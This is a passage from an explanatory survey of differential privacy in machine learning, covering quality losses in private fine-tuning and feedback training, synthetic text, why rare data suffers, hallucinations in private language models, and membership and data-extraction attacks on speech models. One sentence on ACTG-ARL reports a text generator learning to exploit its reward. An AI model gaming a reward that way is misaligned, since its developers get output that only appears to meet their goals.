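*JUMP* (2026), a study of membership inference, gives an unusually clean measure of the quality lost to DP because only the noise varied between runs. The researchers fine-tuned a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text gradually rather than writing from left to right, on scientific papers. Perplexity was 4.7 without DP, 7.1 at ε = 20, 7.9 at ε = 10, 18.7 at ε = 1 and 55.8 at ε = 0.01. Halving ε from 20 to 10 raised perplexity only slightly, while going from 10 to 1 more than doubled it. The researchers warn that their privacy accounting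 isn't good enough to certify a real product, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values of ε.

The JetBrains code-completion model lost much less quality, but its guarantee was much weaker. Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA at ε ≈ 30 per training example. On ChrF++, which measures how closely the suggested code matches the real code, the original model scored 69.3, the private one 74.8 and the non-private one 75.3, so the private model kept about 92% of the improvement from fine-tuning. It kept about 73% on a measure of matching lines and about 70% when another language model judged the suggestions.

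The non-private model was trained on 100 times as many examples, so some of the remaining gap may be due to data rather than DP.

Zheng and colleagues report the smallest losses in quality, but with a serious catch. Their method first fine-tunes the model briefly and records how its parameters change. It then picks 32 or 64 directions that account for most of the change and restricts private training to them. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 125-million-parameter model scored 86.8% at ε = 4, compared with 87.8% without DP.

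That score depends on finding the directions without noise. If a developer does this with the private data, the stated ε doesn't cover everything the data revealed. When Zheng and colleagues made both stages private, with a total ε of 4, the MNLI score fell to 35.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers.

A developer can avoid the problem by finding the directions with similar public data. Zheng and colleagues tested this by using one set of film reviews to find directions for classifying another. The model correctly labelled 90.1% of reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.8% for private LoRA and 95.1% without DP. The 1.3-point gain over private LoRA may overstate the method's advantage. All the private runs used batches of only 32, far below the best sizes in the Muon experiments, and private LoRA could probably have done better with larger batches.

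### Learning from feedback

After pretraining, developers usually train language models on feedback about the models' answers. People may choose which of two answers they prefer, and these choices can reveal a good deal about the people who made them. The developer can then train a reward model to predict the preferences and use its scores to train the language model.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies DP only to the reward model. Training the language model on the reward model's scores is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method did better than earlier private methods at every ε tried.

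Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so DP has to cover that training. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 15% better alignment quality than earlier private methods at ε between 2 and 5. An improvement over other private methods doesn't show how much DP reduces quality. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results similar to those of ordinary DPO, but its guarantee covers one record at a time.

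Protecting everything a person contributed is harder. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) protect all of a user's preferences together, but not the text of the answers the user compared. They show that randomised response, the coin-flipping method from the tax survey, works acceptably for single preferences but poorly at the user level. Their own algorithm reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

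*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* covers training in which feedback comes from a program instead of a person. The program checks the model's answers to problems that may be confidential, such as exam questions. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and training makes the ones the program accepts more likely. Clipping each solution separately would let one problem contribute up to eight clipped gradients, so the researchers combine all eight solutions into one gradient and clip that. Generating more solutions therefore doesn't require more noise.

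They tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using LoRA at ε = 8 for each problem:

- On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 51.6%. The gain was about 85% of what a non-private run achieved.
- On GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, it rose from 70.7% to 74.3%, or about 90% of the non-private gain.
- On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it rose from 66.7% to 71.5%, or 45% of the non-private gain.

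As a check, the researchers ran the same private training without the feedback. Accuracy on MATH and GSM8K stayed within 0.4 points of the starting model's, so the gains came from the feedback.

The 45% is the most informative figure, because CommonsenseQA is the only test on which the private and non-private runs used the same settings. The percentages on the two mathematics tests may be high mainly because there was little to gain. Even the non-private runs improved accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. About half of the private model's 2.5-point gain on MATH came from putting answers in the format the scoring program required. The gain fell to 1.3 points when the researchers accepted other formats.

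Private training on worked solutions to the same mathematics problems, also at ε = 8, produced no measurable improvement. The researchers suggest that clipping is partly responsible, because it caps the length of each solution's gradient. In a long solution, most of that gradient concerns the intermediate steps, which leaves little for the final answer. On CommonsenseQA, where each target was a short statement of the correct option, private training on the answers worked as well as feedback.

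### Synthetic text

A developer can also train a generator with DP and have it write artificial emails or medical notes that resemble the private ones. Because DP's guarantee survives post-processing, the developer can then read this text, share it, or train any number of ordinary models on it without using more of the privacy budget. *DP-RFT* (2026) points out that the people who train the generator with DP-SGD still need access to the original records.

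Private Evolution avoids training a generator. An existing model writes candidate texts. A program then matches each private record to its closest candidate, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The model writes variations on the candidates with the highest noisy counts. Xie and colleagues, who applied the method to text in 2024, reported that private fine-tuning took more than ten times as long as Private Evolution.

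*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) tested a newer method on about 75,000 medical abstracts. A small language model trained on the synthetic abstracts correctly predicted the next token of real ones 32.7% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a model trained on the real abstracts and about 22% for one trained on text from Private Evolution.

A gap of two points is small, but predicting the next token mostly tests whether the synthetic text has the right vocabulary and style. A hospital might also want a model to learn new facts from its records. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tests this by asking questions about facts in the private documents. The generator could lose some of the information when it writes the synthetic text, so the researchers also fine-tuned models with DP on the original documents. This sometimes gave better results, but still far worse than non-private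 training. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in learning the facts privately. Models learned facts better when more documents repeated them.

Developers often want to control what the generator writes, for example to get more examples of a rare type of complaint. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) found that rewarding a generator for following such instructions made it follow them better, but its text stopped resembling the private data because it had learned to exploit the reward. Adding ordinary training on a set of good examples largely solved the problem. The trained generator wrote 5,000 texts in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

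### How the losses compare

The table below covers models trained directly with DP. It includes the earlier Enron experiment by Chua and colleagues because it is the only one here with a user-level guarantee. The measures differ from row to row, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Setting | Privacy unit | ε | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: VaultGemma and Gemma 3, HellaSwag accuracy (newer recipe without DP) | 1,024-token sequence | 2 | 61.0% | 39.1% |
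| Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Enron emails, perplexity (lower is better) | everything one sender wrote | 8 | about 19 | 28.3 |
| Fine-tuning a diffusion language model on scientific papers, perplexity (lower is better) | training example | 10 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifying film reviews, with directions from similar data, accuracy | training example | 4 | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| Code completion at JetBrains, ChrF++ (100 times as many examples without DP) | training example | about 30 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
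| Feedback on MATH, gain in accuracy (different settings without DP) | problem | 8 | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Feedback on CommonsenseQA, accuracy | problem | 8 | 77.3% | 71.5% |

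## Why does rare information suffer most?

DP gives every record, however unusual, the same formal guarantee, which limits how much the model can learn from that record. The model can still learn about a drug side effect that thousands of patients report, because it can rely very little on each patient's record. If only one patient reports the side effect, the model has only that record to learn from, so it can learn less about it.

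Suppose a question has 1,000 equally plausible answers and only one training record contains the right one. A model that never trained on the record would answer correctly 0.1% of the time. At ε = 2, the DP inequality allows training on the record to raise that to at most about 0.7%. This limit applies whether the answer is a secret, such as a PIN, or something a doctor needs to know. If four records contained the answer, group privacy would raise the bound above 100%, so the guarantee would no longer rule out learning it. In practice, models trained with DP-SGD need far more than four repetitions to learn such an answer.

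### Why accuracy requires some memorization

Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why a model that ignored individual records and relied on general patterns would be less accurate on most real data. His argument concerns classifiers, such as a program that labels photographs.

Feldman divides each class into subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species, some close up and some half hidden in foliage. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many with only one example each. Unless the rest of the data reveals the label of such an example, the model can predict that label correctly only by memorizing it. In Feldman's definition, a model has memorized a label if it predicts the label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise.

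Whether memorizing a lone example's label is useful depends on how rare its subpopulation is. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all photographs will often appear once. Similar photographs will keep turning up after training, and the memorized label will help the model classify them. Other lone examples come from subpopulations so rare that the model will probably never see another member, so memorizing their labels doesn't help. A single example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so a model has to memorize the useless labels, including some wrong ones, to benefit from the useful ones.

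Feldman turns this into a lower limit on the error rate:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. His example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. τ₁ is then about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a model that can only guess the labels of these examples has an error rate on new photographs about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which gets about 15% wrong.

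If ε is small, a model trained with DP cannot reliably memorize labels. With ten equally likely labels, a guess is right 10% of the time. At an ε of about 1.8, training on an example can raise the model's chance of predicting that example's label from 10% to at most 60%. At ε = 8 the bound is above 100%, so Feldman's theorem no longer implies any loss of accuracy. Losses at such values come from the way DP-SGD works.

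The theorem also explains why small groups can lose more accuracy than large ones. Feldman considers two equally varied groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations. One has 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. If training limits memorization as much as an ε of 1.8 would, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. Greater variety also increases the loss, to 3.1 points for a group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations.

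The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings match typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

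Feldman's argument is about labels. A model can memorize the label "bird" for an odd picture without being able to reproduce the picture, so the theorem doesn't show that a language model must be able to reproduce Alice's messages to be accurate. This is less reassuring for rare facts, because the model has to memorize the answer itself.

### How clipping and noise hold back small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were the first to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy unevenly (*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, 2019). They cut the number of 8s in a standard collection of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. After ordinary training, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. After DP-SGD with an ε of about 6.2, it still recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

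The model saw few 8s, so it made larger errors on them, which produced larger gradients. During private training, the average gradient for the common digits fell from a length of 23 to 11, while the average for the 8s reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. Clipping limited each gradient to a length of 1, which removed about 91% of a gradient of length 11 and 99% of one of length 110. In ordinary training, the 8s' longer gradients would have helped make up for their small number, but clipping removed that advantage.

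The noise then affected the 8s more because there were so few of them. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each common digit. Even if all the clipped gradients for a digit pointed in the same direction, their sum could reach a length of only about 2.3 for the 8s, compared with 28 for a common digit. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.8. The gradients from common digits could also outweigh those from the 8s wherever the two conflicted.

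Clipping or noise alone did much less damage, and the model still recognised 93% of the 8s in each case. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the 8s' gradients are large enough to overcome the noise, and that without noise, even clipped gradients can slowly adjust the parts of the model that other digits don't affect. Longer private training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

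The same study tested a minority dialect by training models to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε values of 3.87 and 8.99, the private models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the African-American English tweets fell much more than the ordinary model's. The task was artificial, because the researchers had added to 90% of the tweets an emoji that gave away the answer and the dialect. The private models had trouble learning even this obvious hint from 1,000 tweets.

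An overall score can hide such losses. In another experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models with and without DP to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Both were right about 18% of the time. But the private model mostly predicted very popular words, and did worse for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words. The average barely changed because popular words account for most correct predictions.

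Size does not explain every difference between groups. In an experiment classifying photographs of plants and animals, the private model did badly on most of the small classes but well on reptiles, which were also relatively rare in the data.

### Later evidence on uneven accuracy

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) worked out how this happens in a simple image classifier. The error that DP adds to a group depends on the group's share of the data, how much clipping shrinks its gradients, and how strongly its distinguishing features stand out from the noise. Their upper bound on this error is ten times as high for a group with a tenth as much data, all else being equal. The effect also occurs within a class. When they trained a digit classifier at ε = 3, the images it misclassified included more badly written digits than those it classified correctly.

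*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models recognise typical and unusual images of a class. Models trained without differential privacy recognised both about equally well, but models trained with it at ε = 8 were clearly worse on the unusual ones. These experiments are stronger evidence than the paper's mathematical explanation, which compares upper limits on error that can differ even if the actual errors don't.

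All of these experiments used small networks, and most used no public pretraining, which can improve results a lot. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models with DP and came within a few percent of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets, two of them medical. On the medical images, the accuracy gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in non-private models, so DP does not always make a classifier less fair. But a demographic group can contain many thousands of patients, so this result is little evidence of how well DP models recognize a disease that only 20 of them have.

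Public pretraining helps less when the private data looks different from the public data. Xu and Chen pretrained a network on ordinary small photographs and then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 91% with no rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Some of that drop may be unrelated to DP, since rotated pictures are harder for a network that has only seen upright ones. Berrada and colleagues, by contrast, got good results even when the private images differed a lot from the pretraining data. Their models had probably learned from a much broader range of images, so they would have had less to learn from the private data.

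### Rare facts in language models

A language model that has learned little about a rare group can make up a whole paragraph, while a classifier can only choose a wrong label. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* measured how DP affects these fabrications, usually called hallucinations.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data ends in 2020, on Wikipedia articles written later. They used 124 articles on AI and 231 on science, mixed with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles to make the dataset big enough for private training. Then they gave the model a title and had it write the article. A second language model split each text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims the real article supports.

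The researchers also scored VaultGemma and several non-private models without fine-tuning them. GPT-2 XL is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without DP on older articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
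| VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score on AI topics by 4.8 points. With DP, the gain was only 0.9 points at ε = 16, and at ε = 8 the score was 1.3 points lower than before fine-tuning. DP may not have caused that drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on older articles lowered the score even more. It is safer to conclude that the private models learned few of the new facts. They did better on science, where the original model had already learned many of the concepts from other sources.

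The differences for GPT-J are small. When the researchers compared only the worst article on each topic, every drop was statistically significant except the one on AI topics at ε = 16. The effect was clearer when computer science graduate students checked claims about 30 AI topics from the ordinary model and the private model trained at ε = 16. On topics where both models had scored at least 50%, the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

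Some of the made-up answers were far from the truth. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that designs algorithms, both private models described a video game. The ordinary model correctly identified AlphaEvolve as an AI model but got its purpose wrong. One private model repeatedly wrote that the thymus tissue used in a treatment came from pigs, when it comes from human donors. Because the private models kept repeating the same false claims, a user could not expose the errors just by asking several times.

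On many topics, the private model had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong. A developer who checks only perplexity could wrongly conclude that private training had worked well.

VaultGemma's science score is the most worrying result. It was about the same as the score of GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, before any of the science articles existed, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included them. Gemma 3 scored 11 points higher. As with the benchmarks in the previous section, part of VaultGemma's gap to the other Gemma models reflects differences in size or training recipe. VaultGemma did learn something about recent subjects. It scored much higher than GPT-2 XL on AI topics, perhaps because so many web pages discuss them.

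### Why the model guesses instead of leaving a gap

The study found that DP flattens a language model's probabilities for the next token, so more tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen. Private models needed more tokens to cover 90% of the probability, especially at ε = 8. If the correct name loses probability to dozens of similar names, the model will write a wrong one more often, and just as fluently.

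Private fine-tuning also flattened the probabilities on 250 articles that GPT-J had probably seen in its original training, but FactScores barely changed. The private and ordinary models largely agreed on the most likely tokens for these articles. They agreed less on the new articles, which suggests that some of the probability had moved to wrong answers. The results fit this explanation but don't prove that flattening caused the extra errors.

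The researchers found more direct evidence using a tiny artificial language. They made up 25,000 statements, each combining a person, a food and a place, and declared 2,000 of them true. They then trained a very simple model, which counts how often one word follows another, on 200 examples drawn from the true statements. The more noise they added to the counts, the more false statements the model produced, because the noise gave some probability to word pairs that had never occurred in the data.

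### How often a fact has to appear

To find out how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact, the researchers invented 30 facts of the form "the capital of Zephyria is Mordath". They trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing 1 to 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in total. A version of GPT-2 without pretraining did worse: it needed 30 appearances per epoch at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any smaller ε.

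For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives two conflicting thresholds, 7 and 30 repetitions. Seven is more likely to be correct, because the paper also says that the pretrained model needed fewer repetitions than the untrained one.

These thresholds don't apply to larger training runs. The batches contained only 64 sentences, so at ε = 13 the noise-batch ratio was about 9,000 times VaultGemma's. With larger batches at the same ε, a model might learn facts that this one missed. But the most frequent facts were easier to learn than they would be in practice, because each made up about a tenth of the training data, a far larger share than any single fact has in a real dataset. The thresholds are also rough because the test used only five facts at each frequency.

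The noise in this particular training run, not the definition of DP, stopped the model from learning the fact. An ε of 13 for one sentence becomes 780 for a fact in 60 sentences, which would allow a model to learn it perfectly. Noise may also be why Noor and colleagues' private models, trained with equally small batches, reproduced none of the planted phone numbers.

### Rare diseases, dialects and small languages

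These experiments did not test rare diseases or small languages, but they suggest that private training will have the most trouble with information that is scarce in public text. A rare disease may already be well described in public textbooks, so a pretrained model can describe its symptoms before training on any patient records. The private records then only have to add how doctors at one hospital write about the disease. A newly discovered drug reaction has no such description, so a few private records would have to supply all the information. Minority dialects and small languages often have the same problem because they have less public text.

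Developers have several ways to help, each with a price:

- **More contributors.** In Feldman's example, increasing the small group from 10,000 examples to 50,000 cuts its loss from 3.5 points to 1.5. Under user-level DP, the extra examples have to come from more people, since one person can't make up for missing contributors by writing more. A rare disease may not have enough patients, and a small community would have to hand over a larger share of its private data.
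- **Public data.** This can help a great deal if it covers the group. But public collections often have the same gaps as private ones. Xu and Chen point out that more than 45% of the images in ImageNet, a collection often used for pretraining, come from the United States, and only 3% from China and India together. DP fine-tuning also gives no protection to the people in the public data.
- **Reweighting.** In ordinary training, a developer can make rare records count more. With DP-SGD, multiplying their gradients by ten before clipping achieves little, because clipping shortens them again. Multiplying them after clipping lets each rare record change the model ten times as much, so the developer has to add ten times the noise or accept a weaker guarantee for those people. Repeating the records has a similar price. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note, the usual methods for balancing groups can't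 simply be combined with DP-SGD for this reason.
- **Moving the noise.** The hallucination study also tested a method that adds less noise to the parameters that seem most important. It did not reliably reduce errors, and the researchers found gaps in the proof of its privacy guarantee.

Feldman suggests that developers could openly use a larger ε for some groups if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. A clinic might offer this choice to patients with a rare disease, who have the most to gain from a model that recognises it. But those patients are easier to identify, and earlier research cited by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that attacks on trained models already affect under-represented groups the most.

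## Why is speech data hard to protect?

Speech datasets often contain many recordings from few people, which makes DP difficult to use. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) uses VCTK, an English collection with about 400 recordings from each of 109 speakers. If a guarantee covers each recording with ε = 1, group privacy guarantees only ε = 400 for all of one speaker's recordings together. A developer could make each speaker a privacy unit instead, but would then have only 109 units, while fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes tens of thousands.

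A speech recording contains the speaker's voice as well as their words. A developer can delete a name from a transcript and keep the rest, but deleting the voice from a recording would delete the speech too. *VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for testing how well software disguises voices, describes a voice as being as identifying as a fingerprint. It adds that a voice can also reveal gender, accent, emotional state and some health conditions.

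Phones and smart speakers can record bystanders too. If Alice dictates a message on a train while Bob is talking beside her, user-level DP may count the recording only as hers. The same can happen with emails, but an email at least lists its recipients. To find out who is speaking in a recording, the developer would have to recognise their voices. Most of the experiments below used recordings of one person reading aloud, so they don't measure this risk.

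Finally, clipping and noise harm training more when gradients vary a lot in size. In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this variation in speech to differences in the recordings' duration and loudness. The layers of a large speech model can also receive updates of very different sizes.

### Names that a recogniser fills in

A speech recogniser uses context to fill in words that are unclear in the audio, and the words it fills in may come from its training data. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) uses this behaviour in what it describes as the first attack to extract training data from a trained recogniser. In this attack, called noise masking, the researchers replaced a name in a recording with silence or background noise and looked at what the recogniser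 wrote in its place.

Researchers tested a speech recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, by masking the names that followed the word "mister". When silence replaced the name, the recogniser produced the correct name for 11.8% of the masked training recordings and some name from the training data for 55.2%. The 55.2% is weaker evidence of a leak, because any model that has learned English is likely to produce a name after "mister". The 11.8% is hard to explain without memorization, since the recogniser got only 0.9% of the names right (one out of 111) on recordings outside the training data.

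When a synthetic voice read the same training sentences, the rate fell from 11.8% to 1.6%. Much of what the recogniser had memorised therefore seems to depend on the sound of the original recording, so an attacker with only the text would recover less.

Amid and colleagues didn't test DP-SGD as a defence. They expected group privacy to give only a weak guarantee for a name that occurs in many recordings, and they wanted a method that needed little extra computing. Instead, they added background noise to the training recordings and silenced random words. Together, these changes cut the rate of correct names to 0.3% when the attacker filled the gap with silence, and raised the word error rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%. When the attacker filled the gap with other kinds of noise, the recogniser still gave the correct name 5.9% of the time, down from 7.9%. Adding background noise alone made the leak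 worse, at 13.5%.

A speech model can leak names from private recordings even if the developer never trains on their transcripts. Many speech systems start from an encoder, a network that learns general features of speech from audio alone. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) pretrained a 600-million-parameter encoder on audiobooks, then fine-tuned it into a recogniser using other recordings from which they had removed names that follow a title. When noise masked the name in a recording, the recogniser gave the correct name for 1% to 2% of the pretraining recordings and for none of the test recordings. An attacker who ignored unconvincing answers could raise the share of correct ones to as much as 8.5%.

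Removing every pretraining recording that contained such a name almost stopped the attack, but raised the word error rate from 4.0% to 4.4%. It also required the researchers to transcribe the whole dataset first and to know that the attacker wanted names. Adding silence and noise during pretraining worked about as well and did not change the word error rate. Removing repeated phrases did not reliably help, because most names weren't repeated often enough for the software to remove them.

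### Whose recordings did a model train on?

As with text, membership attacks on speech models can look much stronger than they are if members and non-members differ in other ways. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two open models that accept sound and text and respond in text. Both models' developers had documented their training data, so the researchers knew which recordings were members.

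On LibriSpeech, the attack on one of the models had an AUC of 0.94, but a simple classifier that used only the recordings' acoustic properties, without the model, scored 0.998. The official training and test recordings evidently sound different enough to tell apart. On two datasets where such classifiers found almost no difference, one of financial speech and one of everyday sounds, the attacks scored between 0.49 and 0.52, close to guessing.

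Dong and colleagues argue that a model may still memorize that a particular voice said particular words. They replaced the speakers in VoxPopuli, a collection of political speech, with a synthetic voice reading the same text. The attack's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.48 for one model and from 0.68 to 0.50 for the other. But the classifier that never used the model also partly separated VoxPopuli's training and test recordings, with an AUC of 0.67. A synthetic voice removes the original recording conditions as well as the speaker, so either could explain the drop. On the financial speech, where recording conditions matched, the AUC was only about 0.52 to begin with.

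A link between voice and words is therefore a possible leak that still needs better evidence. The low scores don't prove that these models are safe either, because the researchers used attacks without reference models, which make attacks on text much stronger.

Models fine-tuned on a small group of speakers leak more clearly. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one recogniser on 100 VCTK speakers and another on the same group without five of them. The study then trained a classifier to detect, from a recogniser's internal activations, whether a given speaker was in its training data. Using the sixth layer, the classifier was right about the five speakers 75% of the time for the recogniser trained on them and 52% of the time for the other. The difference was smaller in the study's main comparison, at 60.1% against 52.7%.

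Neither recogniser had trained on the recordings in this test, so the classifier must have detected traces of the speakers themselves. A guarantee for single recordings gives little protection against such detection if each person contributed hundreds. Ok and colleagues developed a method to remove the five speakers' influence from the model, which lowered the attack's accuracy to 52.6% without increasing the WER on the remaining speakers. Their method has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might still find traces. The measurements are also uncertain because there were only five speakers to remove.

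Text-to-speech models are an even more obvious risk, because developers often fine-tune them to copy particular voices. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such models and found that they imitated people in the fine-tuning data more closely than other people. With three clips of a person's voice, an attacker could use this difference to infer whether the person was in the data. The attack's AUC was above 0.80 for every model and dataset, and nearly perfect for two models fine-tuned on British dialects. Each experiment involved only 50 speakers, so the exact values are less certain than the large number of recordings suggests.

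The attack also worked on single recordings, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, and it still worked when the recordings used in training and those left out came from the same speakers. The most vulnerable recordings had little silence, many speech sounds close together and a lot of high-frequency sound.

### Training a recogniser with DP

The first attempts to train speech recognisers with DP greatly reduced accuracy. *An Experimental Study on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested an alternative to DP-SGD. Several "teacher" models each learn from a separate part of the private data, and a "student" model learns from their combined predictions, with noise added. On LibriSpeech, the student's word error rate was 26% to 28% lower than with DP-SGD in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 15%.

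*Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models* (2024) reports experiments on a recogniser with 600 million parameters. The best method trained only the bias terms, constants that the network adds at each layer. This also saved memory, but the error rates remained "notably higher" than without DP.

Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) made more progress with a recogniser of about 250 million parameters in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*. They first trained it without DP on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They then simulated federated learning on about 1,600 hours of English from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and treated each of its 34,753 speakers as a user. Each step used about 1,024 speakers. Before federated training, the model got 61.2% of the words in the Common Voice test wrong. Federated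 training without noise lowered this to about 19%, close to the 17.8% from ordinary central training.

When noise was added, the result depended heavily on clipping, which limits the size of each user's update. The usual method scales the whole update by a single factor. Pelikan and colleagues found that updates to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a recording, were about a tenth as large as updates to the normalisation layers. After clipping, the noise drowned out the updates to the attention layers.

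They therefore gave each layer its own clipping limit. If the limits for H layers are C₁ to C_H, the whole update can be no longer than

C = √(C₁² + C₂² + … + C_H²)

The developer can choose the per-layer limits so that C, and therefore the noise and the privacy guarantee, stays the same. Suppose a model has two layers whose updates have lengths 10 and 1, and C is 1. Ordinary clipping shrinks them to about 0.995 and 0.1. A limit of 0.71 on each layer shrinks both to 0.71. Compared with ordinary clipping, the smaller update is about seven times as long, with the same noise, and the larger one is less than a third shorter.

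At the lower of two noise levels, ordinary clipping gave a word error rate of 31.1%, and clipping each layer separately to the same limit gave 21.2%. Setting each layer's limit according to its number of parameters lowered the rate further, to 20.4%. This probably helps because a layer with more parameters receives more total noise, so it needs a higher limit to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio.

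An earlier study of private language models found little benefit from clipping each layer separately. Those models used an older type of network, and Pelikan and colleagues attribute the larger benefit in their own work to the uneven updates in deep transformers. LAMB, the optimizer they used, also rescales the update for each layer. Without noise, LAMB let them use a clipping limit as low as 10⁻⁸ with no loss of quality, although the average update had a length of 0.7.

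### Guarantees for people who were not there

The study's abstract reports a user-level guarantee of ε = 7.2 with a 1.3 percentage point increase in word error rate, and ε = 4.5 with a 4.6 point increase, both at δ = 10⁻⁹. The researchers calculated these guarantees for much larger groups of people, assuming that the error rates would stay the same. The guarantees don't apply to the models they trained.

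| Noise | Speakers | Speakers per step | ε | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, as trained | 34,753 | 1,024 | about 120 million | 20.4% |
| Lower, extrapolated | 69.5 million | 204,800 | 7.2 | 20.4% (assumed) |
| Higher, as trained | 34,753 | 1,024 | about 11 million | 23.7% |
| Higher, extrapolated | 7 million | 204,800 | 4.5 | 23.7% (assumed) |

An ε in the millions provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. It is that large because the noise multiplier in the lower-noise run was only 0.003. With 200 times as many people in each step, each person has 1/200 of the influence on the average, so the same amount of noise on the average gives a noise multiplier 200 times as large, 0.61. When training draws on 69.5 million people, each person also has only about a 0.3% chance of taking part in any step, which strengthens the guarantee further.

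The assumption about error rates is plausible because the averaged updates would contain the same amount of noise, and averaging over more speakers should make them more reliable. Pelikan and colleagues also expect better results if phones do more computing than their simulation allowed. But nobody has run the larger version, and a real deployment would raise problems that the simulation avoids. The simulated phones had a correct transcript for every recording, which real users rarely provide. The privacy calculation also assumes that the server can draw people at random. The researchers expect DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random draws, to give similar results with a somewhat larger population.

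The experiment is good evidence that clipping each layer separately makes a large recogniser more tolerant of noise, but much weaker evidence that a company could offer its users ε = 7.2 with a loss of 1.3 points.

### When a classifier gives everyone the same label

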